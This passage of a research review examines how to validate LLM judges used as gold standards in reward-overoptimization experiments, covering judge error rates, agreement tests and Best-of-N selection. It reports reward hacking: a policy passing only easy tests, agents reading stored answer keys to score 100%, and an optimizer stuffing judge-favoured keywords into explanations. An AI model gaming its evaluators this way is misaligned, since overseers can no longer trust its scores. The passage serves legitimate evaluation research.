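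Researchers could expose this error by hand-checking a sample of the answers that the judge accepts but the rule rejects. Lyu and colleagues avoided most of it by using only problems with whole-number answers, but this narrows the experiment.

Unit tests for code tend to make the opposite error, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* cites an automated attacker that found a known-wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. When Wen and colleagues trained a policy on programming tasks, the policy learned to pass two easy tests, and only the full set showed that it hadn't improved.

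A policy with access to its environment may score well without solving the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their real success rate was 68%. In another case, a wrong reference label led an automated prompt optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. These are one developer's observations on test sets of at most 100 cases, but they show that experiments must keep the policy from reaching the answers as well as hide the rule's verdicts.

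Even when a rule checks answers accurately, scores can improve during training for reasons unrelated to the judge. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* cites, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had seen the problems before. The gains largely disappeared on newer problems and in other model families. A rising gold curve on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the judge's reward, unless a run with random rewards does not produce the same rise.

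### From maths to essays

Judges' error rates vary a lot even among tasks with checkable answers. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of Zhao and colleagues' empty answers on a mixed set of factual questions but 28.2% on competition maths. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on school maths but 3.6% on competition maths. A judge's false-positive rate on one kind of maths can be a poor guide to its rate on another, so it is not a sound basis for correcting scores on essays.

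Maths and essay judges may also make different kinds of errors. A maths judge with a reference mainly checks whether two answers match, while an essay judge has to assess accuracy, relevance, style and omissions, usually without a reference. An essay judge would probably reject an empty response, which a maths judge might accept, but it could still accept a false claim about what the user asked for. Maths problems also mostly lack the kind of omissions that misled judges using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics.

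Maths results are probably a better guide to how exploitation develops than to how often it occurs. The idea behind exposure doesn't depend on maths, but calculating it requires a list of tricks to test. For essays, that list would have to include persuasive arguments and invented context as well as short fixed phrases, and it would be hard to plant or count every form these might take.

Tasks like Wen and colleagues' reading questions come closer to essays because the policy has to write a persuasive argument, though the answer it defends is still either right or wrong. Researchers could extend this approach to free-form writing, such as summaries of documents with known facts or advice on cases with known outcomes, and measure how often the judge accepts false claims. They would still need people to assess the quality of the writing.

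## Does agreement with human raters make a judge a valid gold standard?

Researchers usually justify a gold judge by having people grade a fixed set of answers and checking how often the judge gives the same verdicts. High agreement is good evidence that the judge can grade answers like those in the set. But training moves the policy towards answers that may be rare in the set, so a judge can agree with people on the set and still be wrong about most of the policy's later output.

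### A stricter test of agreement

Researchers usually measure a judge's agreement with human raters by the share of matching verdicts, the correlation between scores, or kappa. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that none of these measures has an agreed pass mark. Comparing the judge with a majority vote also hides disagreements among the raters.

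They propose asking whether the judge is as good a choice as another human rater. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time:

1. For each item, it measures how well the judge's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how well the left-out person's label does.
2. It calculates ρ₁, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and ρ₂, the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
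3. A paired t-test checks the null hypothesis that ρ₁ ≤ ρ₂ − ε. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. The judge passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, the null hypothesis is rejected for at least half of the people.

Suppose that, on 100 items, an expert does better than the judge on 20, the judge does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Then ρ₁ is 0.80 and ρ₂ is 0.85. With ε = 0.2, the p-value is below 0.01, so the judge beats this expert under the test even though it does slightly worse. With ε = 0.1, the judge would not beat the expert.

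On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed. None passed on MT-Bench, where annotators compare two conversations, much as a gold judge compares answers. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time.

Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of another rater of the same kind, on items like those in the sample. The result also depends on who the raters are. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge may pass because the people it was compared with annotated poorly, so they ask researchers to report how well those people agreed with each other.

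### Rare answers that become common

A random sample can miss an exploit that later dominates the policy's output. Suppose 0.1% of the answers in a validation set exploit a flaw in the judge, and the judge accepts all of them, though people would reject them. These answers lower the judge's agreement with people by at most 0.1 percentage points. A random sample of 100 answers has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

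The table shows what happens as training makes the exploit more common. People approve of 60% of ordinary answers, and the judge matches their verdict 80% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad.

| Share of answers using the exploit (%) | Agreement with people (%) | Judge's approval (%) | People's approval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.9 | 56.0 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 60.4 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 30.0 |
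| 90 | 8.0 | 95.6 | 6.0 |

A larger validation set helps only to a limited extent. With 3,000 answers, there is a 95% chance of including at least one exploit, but it would be one of about 600 disagreements between the judge and the human raters.

Real judges with similar agreement rates have produced very different results. AlpacaFarm's annotators agreed with human raters at similar rates but produced different overoptimization curves. Liu and colleagues' training judges agreed with the gold judge at similar rates but led to opposite outcomes. In Lyu and colleagues' maths experiments, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than chance at predicting exploitation.

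Wahi describes a system that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt. The judge favoured certain keywords in the agent's explanations, and the optimizer added them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

### Choosing between answers to the same prompt

Correlation with human scores can be misleading even before training changes the answers. Suppose people score two answers to an easy prompt 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard prompt 3 and 2. A judge scores the same answers 8, 9, 2 and 3. The correlation across all four is 0.95, mostly because people and the judge both give higher scores on the easy prompt, but on each prompt the judge prefers the answer people scored lower.

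In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this effect on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 scored four Llama-model answers to each prompt, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores from an earlier release. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have made over random choice. This method picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

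Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

The gap appeared with all five judges that Landesberg compared on a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain (%) |
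|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6 |

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. But this result comes from choosing between only two answers, and some of the pairs were easy. In tests on 40 and 100 prompts, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini chose less well among four answers when they compared every pair than when they scored each answer separately.

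Including obviously bad answers in a validation set can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though it was no better at choosing between similar answers.

The reference scores only approximate quality, and Landesberg didn't train any policies. But GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't guide training. Those differences also cancel when a gold judge grades several checkpoints on the same prompts, so the gold curve depends on how the judge compares answers to the same prompt. Averaging over many prompts can make even a weak signal usable, provided the judge's errors don't favour some checkpoints over others.

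### Which benchmarks predict overoptimization?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of validation set predict overoptimization. They studied 14 reward models on 500 maths problems, using best-of-n with n up to 1,024 and correctness as the gold reward. For each model, they divided the area between the proxy and gold curves by the area under the gold curve. A value of zero means the proxy follows the gold reward exactly.

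Measuring overoptimization for one reward model took more than 500,000 model calls, so researchers tested 16 benchmark designs that might predict it with less computation. Each design checks whether a reward model scores correct answers above wrong ones. The table shows five of them. An r² of 1 would mean that benchmark scores predicted overoptimization perfectly.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r² with a Mistral policy | r² with a Llama 3 policy |
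|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by an early GPT-4 without preference training | One comparison | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | One comparison | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by GPT-4o in three styles | One by GPT-4o in three styles | Average of nine comparisons | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | Average of nine comparisons | 0.89 | 0.71 |
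| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | Pass only if every correct answer wins | 0.94 | 0.84 |

RewardBench, a popular benchmark, uses the first design for maths, and that design predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell the two apart by length without checking the maths. The third design follows RM-Bench, which rewrites a single answer in several styles. Using answers from different models worked better, probably because they contain a wider range of mistakes.

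The benchmark design that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n was not the one that best predicted results under PPO. One design with an r² near 0.9 for overoptimization reached only 0.74 for PPO performance, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark only to predict their measure of overoptimization. They studied few reward models, mostly on maths, and no gold judges. Still, a validation set for a gold judge could have the same weakness if length or style reveals which answers people preferred.

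*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), a separate paper with a similar title, also reports that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. The paper's slides recommend spending a fixed labelling budget on more answers per prompt rather than on more prompts.

Agreement with people has some predictive value. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, used nine reward models to choose training data for DPO, then had people vote on the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena. The reward models' accuracy on human preferences correlated with the policies' ratings at up to 0.80, though with only nine models the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.95. DPO also trained on a fixed set of the starting model's answers, so the policies had less opportunity to exploit the reward models' flaws than they would in PPO or GRPO.

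### Tuning a judge on its validation set

Agreement is weaker evidence that a judge is valid when researchers measure it on the same labels they used to improve the judge. Wahi's September 2026 field report describes tuning the prompt of a code-quality judge on 15 software directories until the judge gave the exact reference score 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 directories, the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the scores.

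Overfitting probably explains some of the drop, but the labels also differed. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. The tuning set was also so small that, even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true match rate between about 52% and 96%.

### When rankings are right and verdicts are wrong

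A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank training methods correctly. In Frick and colleagues' tests on difficult prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched people's choices in only 56.6% of comparisons, but its ranking of 20 language models had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. A simple baseline, which apparently just favours longer answers, matched 59.8% of choices but had a rank correlation of only 0.34.

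As with pass/fail judges, a judge that compares answers can still rank two methods correctly when its error rates are the same for both. Suppose people prefer method A to method B in 60% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 65% of the time, whichever method they prefer. The judge then prefers A in 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 35% = 53% of comparisons. A is still ahead, but its lead is smaller, so detecting it takes about 11 times as many prompts.

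If a tenth of B's answers, spread evenly over the prompts, became worthless exploits that the judge always prefers, people would prefer A in 64% of comparisons, but the judge would do so in only 48%. Exploits in 6% of B's answers would be enough to reverse the judge's ranking.

The defence is therefore strongest for comparisons between methods that produce similar kinds of answers and have had little chance to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It can also hold when one method is better by a wide margin. It is weaker for comparisons between early and late checkpoints, which overoptimization experiments depend on, because later checkpoints have had more training against a proxy that may share the gold judge's flaws.

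A judge that ranks finished models well also isn't necessarily safe to train against. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, how well a reward model ranked existing language models barely correlated with how people rated the policies trained on its choices.

### Validating during training

Better validation would use fresh labels from several points in training, including the start, the apparent peak of the gold score, any sudden jump, and the end. The labels could come from people, or from rules on tasks with checkable answers.

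Comparing an early and a late answer to the same prompt tests the trend directly. For example, if the judge prefers the later answer in 70% of pairs but people prefer it in only 50%, the judge overestimates the improvement. If there are 200 pairs and the judge and people disagree on 30% of them, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points.

Researchers could also repeat the alternative annotator test at each checkpoint. In the earlier example, the judge and the expert tied on 65 of 100 items. If exploits that misled only the judge replaced five of those items, the p-value would rise to about 0.06 and the judge would no longer beat that expert. The test can therefore detect a fairly uncommon exploit, but only if the sample includes the policy's current answers.

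An average over all prompts can hide a weakness in one category. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted training results better than its average score did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each type of prompt as well as overall.

If researchers change the judge's prompt after seeing these labels, they need new labels to test the revised judge. Hurried raters can be misled too, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. It may therefore be better to label fewer answers and give raters more time and access to sources.
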